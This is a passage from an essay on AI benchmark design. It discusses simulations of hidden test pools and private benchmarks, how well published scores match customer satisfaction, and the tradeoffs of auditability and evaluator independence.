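They also derived a formula for the best number of tasks to draw, but it was only a rough guide. At a renewal rate of 1 percent, the formula gave about 10 tasks per round, while the best number in the simulation was 3. At 10 percent, it gave about 12, while the best number was 34, although a wide range of choices worked almost equally well.

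The simulation supports a more practical version of the reply to Raji and colleagues. If a few skills determine performance on all tasks, two tasks that need a similar mix of skills must have similar scores, so an evaluator who covers the skills can leave out most of the tasks. But the simulation assumes this structure and excludes benchmark-specific gains. Only the skills come from real data. The developer's behavior, its fixed capacity and its knowledge of the hidden skills are all assumptions, so the results show that the mechanism can work under those assumptions, but not that real developers would respond this way.

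### A simulated market with private tests

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market to study the effects of private tests. Three of the researchers also worked on *Strategic Evaluation*. The simulation had six developers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers. In the main runs, language models made the developers' investment decisions across 40 rounds.

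For each of 13 benchmarks, the study measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of customers whose needs resembled that benchmark. Moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks reduced the gap on ten and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When the developers' decisions followed simple rules instead, the gap shrank on nine and widened on four.

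The gap widened when the private version of a test put more weight on abilities that models already had. Suppose a model scores 50 on medical knowledge and 70 on reasoning. It would score 57 on a public clinical test that is 65 percent knowledge and 35 percent reasoning. On a private version with a 55–45 split, it would score 59, though it would be no more useful to doctors who need medical knowledge.

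Secrecy alone had no consistent effect. When the private tests measured the same mix of abilities as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 percent of the runs, about what chance would produce. In the rule-based runs, at least 93 percent of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and developers barely changed what they built.

This doesn't refute the theory behind hidden pools. The rule-based developers couldn't tell which tests were private, and the language models' instructions didn't encourage targeting or avoiding them. The private tests were also variations on known benchmarks, not unknown kinds of task. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction. Their hypothesis still gives evaluators a reason to check that a private test measures the same abilities as the public test it replaces.

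### What the public can check

Hidden tests are harder to audit. People can find wrong answers in MMLU because its questions are public. If a hidden test has similar mistakes, only the evaluator can find them, and a developer that thinks its model was scored unfairly can't examine the evidence. Customers also can't judge whether the tasks resemble their own work. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that hiding tests reduces auditability and public accountability, but leave this out of their calculations.

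The evaluator must also be honest and independent. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may have conflicts of interest if the developers they evaluate pay them or buy other services from them. A group of independent evaluators has proposed minimum conditions for such work, including rules on access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw. Unequal access would be especially damaging with a hidden pool, because a developer that learned what was in it could prepare for those tasks alone while its rivals spread their effort, and the public would have no way to tell.

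Revealing the tasks after each round would let outsiders check past scores, but it would also cause leakage. An evaluator could instead show the full pool to a few independent auditors who promise to keep it secret. They could look for wrong answers, check that the draw was random and confirm that every developer had the same information. The public would then have to trust the auditors instead of checking for itself.

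A customer can avoid much of this problem by running its own hidden test. A law firm could draw 100 jobs at random from last year's work, remove confidential details and try several models on them. The firm would know what the sample represents, developers could not prepare for those jobs, and the firm would have no reason to deceive itself. But with pass-or-fail marking, each model's success rate would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the test might not distinguish between the leading models. The results would also be of little use to an organization that does different work, such as a hospital.
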